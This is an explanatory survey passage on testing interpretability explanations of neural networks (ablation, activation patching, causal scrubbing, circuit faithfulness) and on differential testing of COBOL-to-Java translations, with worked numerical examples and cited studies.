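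Chen's results cast doubt on the size of the scores but do not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the leaky snippets and on natural text, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In one published comparison, an SAE with 131,000 features beat one with 16,000 by 0.03 on token-marking. The leak could not have produced this lead, because the counting rule does slightly better on the smaller SAE. When Llama scored the two SAEs, removing the leak changed the gap between them by only 0.004, but Llama had not reproduced the larger SAE's lead even with the leak.

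The test for damaged rankings may also have been too weak to find any. When Chen planted an artificial clue in half of the features, the test found no damage in 200 attempts. But the clue had raised the scores while hardly changing the order of the features, so there was little damage to detect. No one yet knows how well the test would work on a distorted ranking.

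## Intervening on the parts an explanation names

The scores in the previous section measure how well an explanation predicts when a neuron or feature fires. But a part can fire on exactly the words its explanation lists and still have no effect on the network's output. Later layers may not use its signal, or they may rely on another part that carries the same information. Researchers therefore distinguish the information a network encodes from the information it uses.

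*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they come closest to. In a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 activations at the word "Tower". The researchers then copied those activations into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This intervention showed how the network would use the candidate words, which the logit lens alone had not shown.

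There are four main kinds of intervention, listed here from the weakest test of an explanation to the strongest:

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | What counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets a part's activation to zero or to its average | How much the behaviour suffers | The behaviour survives without a part that it supposedly needs |
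| Activation patching | Copies in the part's activation from a run on another input | How far the output moves towards the other input's output | The output stays put, although the part supposedly carries what differs between the inputs |
| Interchange intervention | Does the same with a part that supposedly holds one variable of an algorithm | How often the output is the one the algorithm predicts | The network gives a different answer |
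| Causal scrubbing | Replaces every activation that the explanation treats as replaceable | How much of the network's performance survives | Performance falls |

### Removing a part

Suppose that, according to an explanation, a network needs a certain feature to write female pronouns. A researcher can set the feature to zero and check whether "her" and "she" become less likely. If they stay just as likely, the explanation is probably wrong.

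A drop in performance is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron's activation normally stays near 5, setting it to 0 puts the network in a state that never normally occurs, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to the neuron's average is slightly better. Either way, ablation can't show which information mattered. While a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations record that the text is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. Removing any of this information could make the answer wrong.

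Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because some networks have backup parts that take over when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. A part that normally adds 10 to the correct word's score would then appear to add only 3.

### Patching in an activation from another input

Activation patching is more selective because the researcher chooses what differs between two inputs. The researcher runs the network on one prompt and saves its activations, runs it on a similar prompt, and then repeats the second run with one part's activation replaced by its saved value from the first run.

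The usual measure is based on logits, the scores a network gives to each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| "The Colosseum is in" | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| "The Colosseum is in", with one part's activation from the Louvre run | 13 | 14 | −1 |

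The share of the gap that the patch closes is

(−1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)) = 5/10 = 0.5.

This one part therefore moves the output halfway from Rome to Paris, which supports an explanation that the part carries the landmark's identity. A share near 0 would count against that explanation. The patched network still outputs "Rome", so a researcher who checked only the answer would miss the effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it also reveals parts that push against the right answer.

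A patch tests only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here are in English, so a part that records the language would score 0 however much the network relied on it. To find that part, Heimersheim and Nanda would take the activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro". An explanation can therefore fail a patching test simply because the researcher chose the wrong prompts.

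The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose the network gives the right answer on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two parts, A and B, that feed a third:

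| How the third part works | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | The behaviour breaks |
| It needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still right |

Anyone who tried only one direction could conclude that A does nothing. An explanation should therefore state whether a part is necessary, sufficient or both.

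### Interchange interventions

Patching shows whether an output changes, but an explanation that describes an algorithm also predicts what the output should become. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for this kind of research. In this theory, an explanation is a simpler algorithm that faithfully summarises what the network computes. Each variable of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and an interchange intervention tests that correspondence.

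Suppose a network adds three numbers and, according to an explanation, stores the sum of the first two in a certain group of neurons before adding the third. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, which should give 6 and 15. The researcher then reruns it on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the group's activations with those from the run on 4, 5, 6. If the explanation is right, the group now holds 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the network does not use the group, and 15 would suggest that the group also carries the third number. Ordinary patching would count both 12 and 15 as an effect, but only 12 fits the explanation.

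The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the explanation predicts. It can show that an explanation is wrong about the mechanism even when the explanation correctly predicts every output without swaps.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a whole network also implies that many things don't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests all of these claims together. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram that shows which parts matter, what each one represents and which parts feed into which. A program then works back from the output towards the input. Wherever the explanation implies that another activation would work equally well, the program substitutes one from a randomly chosen input.

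In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D checks whether either test succeeded, and part C is irrelevant. On the input 5, 6, 7, the program can replace A's activation with the one from 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also above 3, and C's activation with one from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

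Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A score of 100% meant the network kept its original performance, and 0% meant it did no better than with shuffled labels. Two partial explanations of the mechanism scored 88% and 84%. An explanation that combined them scored 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

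The method also exposed gaps in an accepted account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". The simple account recovered only 35% of the performance of a small two-layer model. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting information flow along more routes.

Such a gain is not always progress, because an explanation that claims less can also score higher. An explanation in which every detail of the network matters would permit no replacements and score 100%, but it would be as vacuous as the postcondition `ensures true`. A causal scrubbing score therefore means little unless the reader also knows how much the explanation rules out.

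A false explanation can also pass. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which one a part detects. An explanation can also score too well by omitting parts that suppress a behaviour. A few months after publication, one author commented that they no longer knew what the scores meant, or whether a middling score made an explanation mostly right or basically wrong. In a later review, an author still called the metric the most reasonable available, but said its negative results had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability.

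### Testing GPT-4's explanations of neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used both prediction and intervention to test OpenAI's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The explanations are old, but the study still clearly shows that the two kinds of test can give different results.

In the observational mode, the researchers read an explanation as the claim that the neuron has an activation above zero on all the words the explanation describes, and only on those words. They sampled 300 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To test "all", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each into a sentence. To test "only", they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

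On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the words that fitted its explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the words on which the neuron fired (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons scored 0. Among these 300 explanations, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores. The strict threshold may have lowered recall, because it counted a barely active neuron as firing, and OpenAI's explainer had received mainly the strongest activations.

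The errors were often informative. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The days it missed did not follow "on", so the preposition seems to have mattered more than the day. Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes", responded about as strongly to "drastic" and "major".

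Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from several neurons at once. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.73 with 16 neurons chosen for their explanations and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer. Information about a concept can evidently be spread across so many neurons that finding it in one is weak evidence of what that neuron is for.

In the intervention mode, they tested whether the network uses the neurons in the way the explanations suggest. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and two tasks for each that GPT-2 XL could do reliably. One task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". Let b and s be two versions of a prompt that differ only in the concept, such as the country, and let z be the activation of neuron a on s. If a carries the concept, then

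output on b with a set to z = output on s.

In the paper's example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2001" if the neuron is given the value it has on "The year after 2000 is".

The researchers used 256 pairs of prompts per task and swapped many neurons at a time. They selected the neurons in three ways: at random, by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test inputs. On most tasks, the neurons selected by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. The neurons selected by explanation for numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons selected by their activations.

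Selecting neurons by their activations had an advantage because it used the test inputs, but it shows that some neurons did have an effect and that the explanations failed to identify them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. Choosing which neurons to edit at random would have worked about as well as using GPT-4's explanations.

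The explanations may be only partly at fault. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the behaviour, so a neuron may be too small a unit to have a describable role. They also attribute part of the problem to the vagueness of English. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They would prefer explanations in a formal medium, such as a programming language.

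### Describing a feature by its effects

One remedy is to give the explainer evidence about what a feature does as well as what activates it. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, do this for features in transcoders, which stand in for part of a network. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one is approximately

activation of the earlier feature × (d · e),

where d is the direction in which the earlier feature writes and e is the direction the later one reads. If the activation is 4 and d · e is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later one's input. The second factor depends only on the weights, so the researchers can calculate it without running any text.

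WeightLens uses a network's weights to list words that should activate a feature, then runs the network on each word and keeps the words that activate it. It doesn't need an explainer or a large body of text, but it works only for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. It found valid descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

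CircuitLens, the second method, handles features that depend on context. It traces which earlier words made the feature fire, lets the model write 15 more tokens, and calculates which of those the feature helped to produce. The explainer sees only these words instead of whole passages. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B fires on certain verbs and the word "on". A description of its activations alone would miss its main effect, which is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

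These calculations treat the network's attention patterns as fixed, so they only estimate what an intervention would do. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tested the descriptions with FADE, whose faithfulness measure changes a feature and checks whether the model then writes about the described concept. Scores were low in most layers for every method, including those based on activations alone. They attribute this to redundancy, since other features can compensate for a change in one, and suggest intervening on groups of features. Their explanation is plausible, but a low score could also mean that the description of the effect is wrong, and testing one feature at a time can't distinguish between these possibilities.

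### Faithfulness scores for circuits

A circuit is already a group of parts, so redundancy is less of a problem. The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, which completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task and measured its faithfulness as

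100% × (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", circuit only) / (the same difference, full model).

Each logit difference is an average over many sentences of this type. The circuit scored 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes that all seemed reasonable:

- **Nodes or edges.** Wang's team described the circuit as a set of connections (edges) but ablated whole components (nodes). Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores.
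- **Replacement values.** Wang's team replaced each activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Activations from single sentences of that kind gave lower scores. Averages over more sentences gave higher ones.
- **Positions.** Scores fell when the researchers ablated at every word instead of only where the circuit's description called for it.
- **Sentences.** The circuit did better when the right answer was the second name in the sentence than when it was the first.

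The test that best matched the original hypothesis, with connections and specific positions, gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone produced a stronger preference for the right name than the full model did. The explanation presumably omits something outside the circuit that weakens this preference.

The score also depends on whether the averages are taken before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Averaging first, as Wang's team did, gives 2.5/3, or 83%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 60%, which average to 130%. Real scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. A good average can therefore hide many sentences on which the circuit behaves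 very differently from the model.

Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but patching from another input leaves the information intact, so the circuit can omit it. Similarly, replacing activations with averages from other sentences about people tests how GPT-2 chooses between two names, while zero ablation also tests how it predicts that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which circuit is best for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation.

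A single faithfulness score also doesn't show whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes statistical tests for three claims: that the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and that the circuit is minimal. It applies them to six published circuits. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. But in two of the six, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. An explanation that assigned a role to each of the removed connections would be wrong about many of them.

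*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends comparing each circuit with random sets of parts of the same size. This serves the same purpose as an explanation-free baseline, since a circuit that preserves 80% of a behaviour is unimpressive if random sets preserve 75%. The survey also recommends measuring specificity, the circuit's effect on the target behaviour as a share of its effects on all the behaviours tested. If removing a circuit disrupts every behaviour, the circuit may be necessary for handling pronouns without being specific to them. According to the survey, circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and few are small, necessary and sufficient at once.

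Benchmarks can make scores more comparable by fixing the tasks and the measurements. Barez and colleagues list four:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MIB (2025) | Whether methods find the right circuits, and the parts that hold a given variable |
| RAVEL (2024) | Whether features isolate a concept, using interchange interventions |
| AxBench (2025) | Whether methods can steer a model towards a concept |
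| SAEBench (2025) | How well SAEs copy activations and perform in practical interventions |

A shared benchmark makes it harder to choose whichever ablation gives a circuit the best score, but its tasks may not match the question that a particular explanation is meant to answer. All these scores also come from samples of inputs, whereas a proof can show that a circuit matches its model on every input in some range.

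### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

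They searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted all its activations. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

One study started with two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps of each. For example, a network could compute "A or B, but not both", or it could get the same answers by computing "A without B, or B without A". The study found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms had such matches, so two incompatible accounts of the same network passed the strictest causal test.

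Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

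The totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because many of the circuits must overlap heavily. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a false explanation has few chances to fail. Language models face far more varied inputs, and nobody can list all their candidate circuits, so the result may not carry over to them. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why. Preferring the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different account.

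They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be the only valid one as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Defenders of one method for finding variables in networks argued similarly. When critics said that the method's interventions might activate pathways the network normally leaves dormant, so that the explanation would misdescribe the mechanism, the defenders answered that the explanation could still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

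This reply works only for the inputs and changes that someone has tested. Two explanations of a network may give the same predictions for every swap tried so far and different ones for the next, just as two accounts of the fee routine give the same predictions until a programmer widens the short field. Anyone designing a pragmatic test therefore has to specify in advance how the explanation will be used. The Redwood author who had lost confidence in the scrubbing scores proposed tests of this kind, such as whether an explanation helps someone construct inputs that make the model fail, or tell apart two mechanisms behind the same behaviour.

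## Running the original and its replacement side by side

When a bank replaces the fee routine, its programmers can check the new version by running it and the old one on the same inputs and examining every difference in output, a method known as differential testing. The original program's output serves as the expected result, so they don't need a specification or a list of right answers.

The method comes from compiler testing. A compiler turns source code into machine code, and nobody can work out by hand what thousands of randomly generated programs should print. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, instead gave each program to several C compilers and compared the results. A result that differed from the others might indicate a bug. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years doing this and reported more than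 325 previously unknown bugs. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggested which one was wrong. Their generator had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, because correct compilers may produce different results for them.

A company that replaces old software has only two programs to compare, so it can't settle a disagreement between them by majority vote. Instead, it treats the original as correct by definition and counts every difference against the replacement.

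### A translation as an executable explanation

A translation into a modern language is also an explanation of the original, in a form that a computer can run. It gives a definite output for every input, so nobody has to ask whether it means "all" or "only". Here are two Java translations of the fee routine, where `%` gives the remainder after division:

```
int feeA(int balance) { return balance < 500 ? 12 : 0; }
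int feeB(int balance) { return balance % 1000 < 500 ? 12 : 0; }
```

On a balance of 1,250, the COBOL routine and feeB charge 12, while feeA charges nothing. The COBOL routine and feeB give the same fee on every balance the field can hold.

Matching outputs are evidence only about the code that ran. Suppose a model writes feeB and adds the false comment "accounts below 500 pay 12". Every test can still pass, because comments don't affect how the program runs. To check the comment by differential testing, someone would first have to write a program from the comment alone, as in the experiments that regenerate code from documentation.

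### Preparing the comparison

De Marco, Iancu and Asinofsky (2018), in *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered*, describe moving an American newspaper's home-delivery system, in use since 1979, from COBOL to Java. They call testing "the most vexing area of work". A comparison of this kind usually has five steps:

1. **Get the original running.** IBM runs the COBOL on a mainframe. Other teams compile it for an ordinary computer with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler.
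2. **Replace the surroundings.** Databases, files and terminals give way to mocks, which are stand-ins that return prepared answers.
3. **Generate inputs.** These include the answers that the mocks will return as well as the program's own variables.
4. **Normalise the outputs.** Software removes differences in format that don't matter.
5. **Compare.**

*Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates these steps for IBM's translation product. A debugger stops the COBOL program at each database call, skips the call and puts the prepared answer into memory. The tool then writes Java tests that use the same answers and check that the Java outputs match those the COBOL program produced.

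The fourth step requires judgement about which differences matter. COBOL pads text with spaces to fill a fixed-length field, so IBM's tests ignore trailing spaces. Another project, *SEDCoT*, counts extra spaces and leading zeros as errors when it repairs a translation. Trailing spaces do no harm on a screen, but they matter in a file that another program reads by column. McKeeman printed only a few digits of decimal numbers because rounding differences didn't interest him, but they would matter to a bank.

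The comparison can also omit outputs. One paragraph in IBM's trial had 31 output variables, but its Java tests made only three checks. Some COBOL variables become local to a Java method, where a test cannot read them.

A second IBM team found running the code less useful. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that evaluates new versions of the same product, and reports that running the code had so far given the lowest return of all the team's techniques. The product translates one COBOL paragraph at a time. If each of ten paragraphs has a 90% chance of being right, the whole program has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰), and building a separate test environment for every paragraph takes too much work.

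They rely mainly on static checkers, which compare the two texts for matching variables, calls and database operations, and on a model judge. In a demonstration with three planted errors, the static checkers found two. The judge found the third but missed the other two, flagged something that was not a problem, and scored the translation 5 out of 7. IBM's later *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation LLMs Augmented with Program Analysis* also uses a model judge and reports a median functional score above 75%, which is the judge's rating of the code rather than the share of outputs that matched.

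### Finding inputs that reach rare branches

A test can expose an error only in code that it runs. Testers therefore measure branch coverage, the share of possible condition outcomes in a program that the tests have exercised. Hans and colleagues use symbolic execution to raise it. A symbolic execution tool treats the inputs as unknowns, follows a path through the program and collects the conditions that lead down that path. A solver then looks for input values that satisfy those conditions. In the fee routine, one path requires the last three digits of the balance to be below 500, and the other requires 500 or more.

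IBM's tool represents each field as a series of bytes, which captures COBOL's number formats exactly but produces very large formulas. *Performance Improvement of Automated Test Input Data Generation by Using Value Concretization* describes how these formulas slow the solver, and speeds it up by assigning specific values to some of the unknowns. The tool covered every branch in 43 of the 51 COBOL paragraphs that had more than one path.

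The generated tests exposed an error in one of the ten translated paragraphs for which Hans and colleagues list results. The COBOL loop ran until a flag equalled "Y", but the Java version ran only while the flag equalled "N". The two behave the same if the flag is always "Y" or "N". The solver's only constraint was that the flag not equal "Y", and it produced a value that was not "N" either. A programmer who thought of the flag as yes-or-no might never have tested such a value.

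In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) used symbolic execution to repair translations from COBOL to C. They found no open tool that could symbolically execute COBOL directly, so GnuCOBOL first converts each program into correct but almost unreadable C, which KLEE explores to generate tests. A language model separately writes a readable translation, adds its own tests and repairs the translation wherever its output differs from the original program's. If two rounds of repair fail, software cuts each failing input down to the shortest one that still fails, which makes the cause easier to find.

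To score the results, Entin and colleagues took 319 small programs, with a median of 32 lines, and made 500 new inputs for each by shuffling or shortening the program's sample input, changing its spacing or inserting unprintable characters. GPT-4o-mini's translations passed 39% of these tests on average without repair and 72% with it. A translation's readability had no visible relation to how many tests it passed. All four models in the study are well over a year old.

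The 500 inputs reached 88.42% of statements but only 52.97% of branches. No translation passed on all of them, which Entin and colleagues take as a sign that the tests are comprehensive, but one type of strange input could be enough to fail every translation. In one of their examples, a program reads two strings and prints "foo" if they are equal. It also prints "foo" when the user enters nothing, because GnuCOBOL gives both variables the same starting value. A translation that printed nothing would fail that test, though perhaps no user would mind.

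*SEDCoT* also shows that higher branch coverage doesn't always make tests more useful for repair. KLEE's tests covered slightly fewer branches than the tests written by language models (47% against about 52%). Yet with GPT-4o-mini, repair guided by KLEE's tests alone raised the pass rate to 66%, while repair guided by the model's own tests raised it to 55%. Entin and colleagues explain that symbolic execution produces more extreme and malformed values, which reveal errors that ordinary values on the same branch don't.

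In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026), Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express started with six algorithms that search for test inputs. One tries every pair of values for any two inputs, another prioritizes inputs unlike those already tried, and a third learns which values tend to reach new branches. All six stalled at branch counts within two or three of one another, which suggested that no input their test set-up could supply would reach the remaining code.

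The method, called the Locksmith Loop, then changes the programs. An analysis program finds the COBOL paragraphs that no input has reached and starts with the one that has the most untested branches. An AI agent proposes a change that would reach it, such as calling it directly or making a mocked file return a particular value. Software makes the same change to the COBOL and the Java, and keeps it only if it adds coverage and the two versions still agree. The versions agree if they enter the same paragraphs, perform the same external operations in the same order and finish with the same values. The search then resumes from the newly reached code. On the largest program, this raised the number of paragraphs reached from 110 to 135, out of 142.

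| Program | Lines of COBOL | Branch coverage | Accepted tests that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample, small | 430 | 96.8% | all |
| Public sample, medium | 924 | 74.0% | 38 of 38 |
| Internal program | 4,114 | 91.90% | 166 of 166 |

The perfect scores in the last column reveal little about how often the first translation was wrong, because the method accepts a test only if the two programs match on it. When they didn't match, the agent proposed repairs to the translator or the mocks until they did. A forced entry may also run a paragraph with values that the real program would never give it.

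The follow-up paper, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026), avoids forced entries. Its method starts at the target branch, finds values that trigger it, and works back through the calling paragraphs to inputs that would produce those values. A test counts only if it reaches the branch from the program's normal start and gives the same result on a second run. On a program of 33,429 lines, this produced 849 tests that covered 78.1% of branches. After the team repaired 61 defects in the Java, it matched the COBOL on all 849 tests.

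### What passing means

If a share p of inputs exposes a difference, n random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a replacement differs from the original on 1 input in 1,000, the chance that 500 independent random tests all miss the difference is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Daikon, which infers a program's properties from its test runs, uses the same calculation to judge whether a property held in every run only by chance.

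| Inputs that expose the difference | Chance that 500 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

If the replacement matches the original on 500 inputs in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the two differ on fewer than about 0.6% of inputs. A system that handles a million transactions a day could still get nearly 6,000 of them wrong.

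The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive. If every test balance is below 1,000, feeA matches the COBOL routine no matter how many tests are run. Branch coverage doesn't help, because balances of 400 and 700 exercise both branches. Symbolic execution might not help either, because a solver could satisfy the two branch conditions with balances of 0 and 500.

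Small fixed test suites miss many differences. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models simplify or speed up Python programs, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 gave a different output from the original on at least one input, and 202 of those had passed all the tests that came with the program. The suite with about 21 tests per program missed as large a share as the one with three. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but the weakness of the test suites does not depend on the model.

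Newer tools automate more of the search. *DIFUZZI* (2026) has a language model write a generator of valid inputs, then steers the inputs towards code that has not yet run. *Kaizen* (2026), which tests translations of scientific software, also rewrites the original in several equivalent ways and checks whether the translator handles every version.

The best evidence of what a pass is worth comes from the larger American Express study. Ferenczi and colleagues planted 450 defects in the Java program, 45 of each of ten types and one at a time, and reran the tests. The tests detected 47.6%. The results for seven of the types were:

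| Planted defect | Reached by a test | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 |
| Changed comparison | 43 | 22 |
| Overlapping field read from the wrong position | 19 | 6 |
| Wrong sign on a decimal number | 37 | 6 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0 |

The tests detected missing steps well but often missed wrong numbers. Of 32 undetected defects that the team examined, 6 did not change the program's behaviour. The other 26 could be detected only with input values that were absent from every test that reached the defective line. The error in feeA is similar because it appears only when a balance crosses a boundary. A translation could therefore match the original on all 849 tests and still charge the wrong customers.

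### Mocks, compilers and old bugs

Both programs get their responses from the same mocks, so the tests can include situations that never occur in real use and miss ones that do. For example, a mock may report success where the real database would reject a record. Mocks can also hide errors in output. In the larger study, when mocks handled a file, the comparison checked that each program wrote a record but not what the record contained.

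A COBOL program can test for a particular database error code, such as the one for an invalid clause. Hans and colleagues point out that the translated Java receives a general exception instead, so a test cannot make it run the branch for that code.

Running the original under a different compiler can also change its results. Entin and colleagues treat GnuCOBOL as the authority because it passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in a standard COBOL suite, but a mainframe program may depend on details that the suite does not cover. Mainframes usually store text in an encoding called EBCDIC, which sorts letters before digits, while ordinary computers use ASCII or its successors, which sort digits first. A condition that compares an account code with "A" can therefore give different results on the mainframe and under GnuCOBOL. If the Java version also runs on an ordinary computer, it may match GnuCOBOL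 but differ from the program the bank uses. In the larger American Express study, 8 of the 69 lasting repairs corrected errors in the test version of the COBOL, the mocks or the recording software, which were supposed to supply the right answers.

Even a perfect oracle reproduces the original's bugs. Ferenczi and colleagues recommend copying the old behaviour exactly, bugs included, and improving the program only afterwards, because maintainers would otherwise have to investigate every change as a possible error. If the new fee routine charged only balances below 500, half of all balances from 1,000 upward would show a difference, and an accidental error among them would be easy to overlook. But copying the bug means customers go on paying a fee that the bank may never have intended. A bank that knows about the problem can limit its effect by correcting the fee separately, right after the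 comparison, and checking that only the expected fees change.

### Replacement networks

Researchers run a similar test on neural networks. They run a language model on sampled text, replace the activations at one layer with the output of an SAE or a transcoder, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then measure how much this increases the model's cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the token that actually came next). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls the increase the splice cost. The comparison of GPT-4 with a model trained on a tenth of the computing power came from this kind of test.

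Many papers convert the cost into a score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_replaced) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. With invented losses of 3.0 for the original, 3.35 for the replacement and 10.0 for zeros, the score is 6.65/7 = 0.95. That sounds excellent, but a rise of 0.35 means that the model typically gives the right token about 30% less probability than before. The score looks high because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage.

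Loss also considers only the token that actually came next. A replacement could make the model better on one text and worse on another, leaving the average unchanged. To avoid this, *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a model of patients' disease histories, compares the full set of predictions. If P(t) is the probability that the original gives to token t, and Q(t) the probability after the replacement, the difference is

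KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)).

This is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical, so it comes closer to comparing the outputs of two programs.

Comparing the activations themselves takes less compute, but it can mislead. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, dominated by a few huge activations, and the SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Conversely, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a small selection of the model's own neurons, with a light correction trained on top, copied the activations less accurately than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better.

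Small errors can also build up when several layers are replaced. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained one set of replacements without a loss term that helps them work with the surrounding layers. Each replacement still closely matched its target activations, but the model's predictions drifted, most of all when the final layers were replaced. An explanation that covers several layers therefore needs a test that replaces all of them together.

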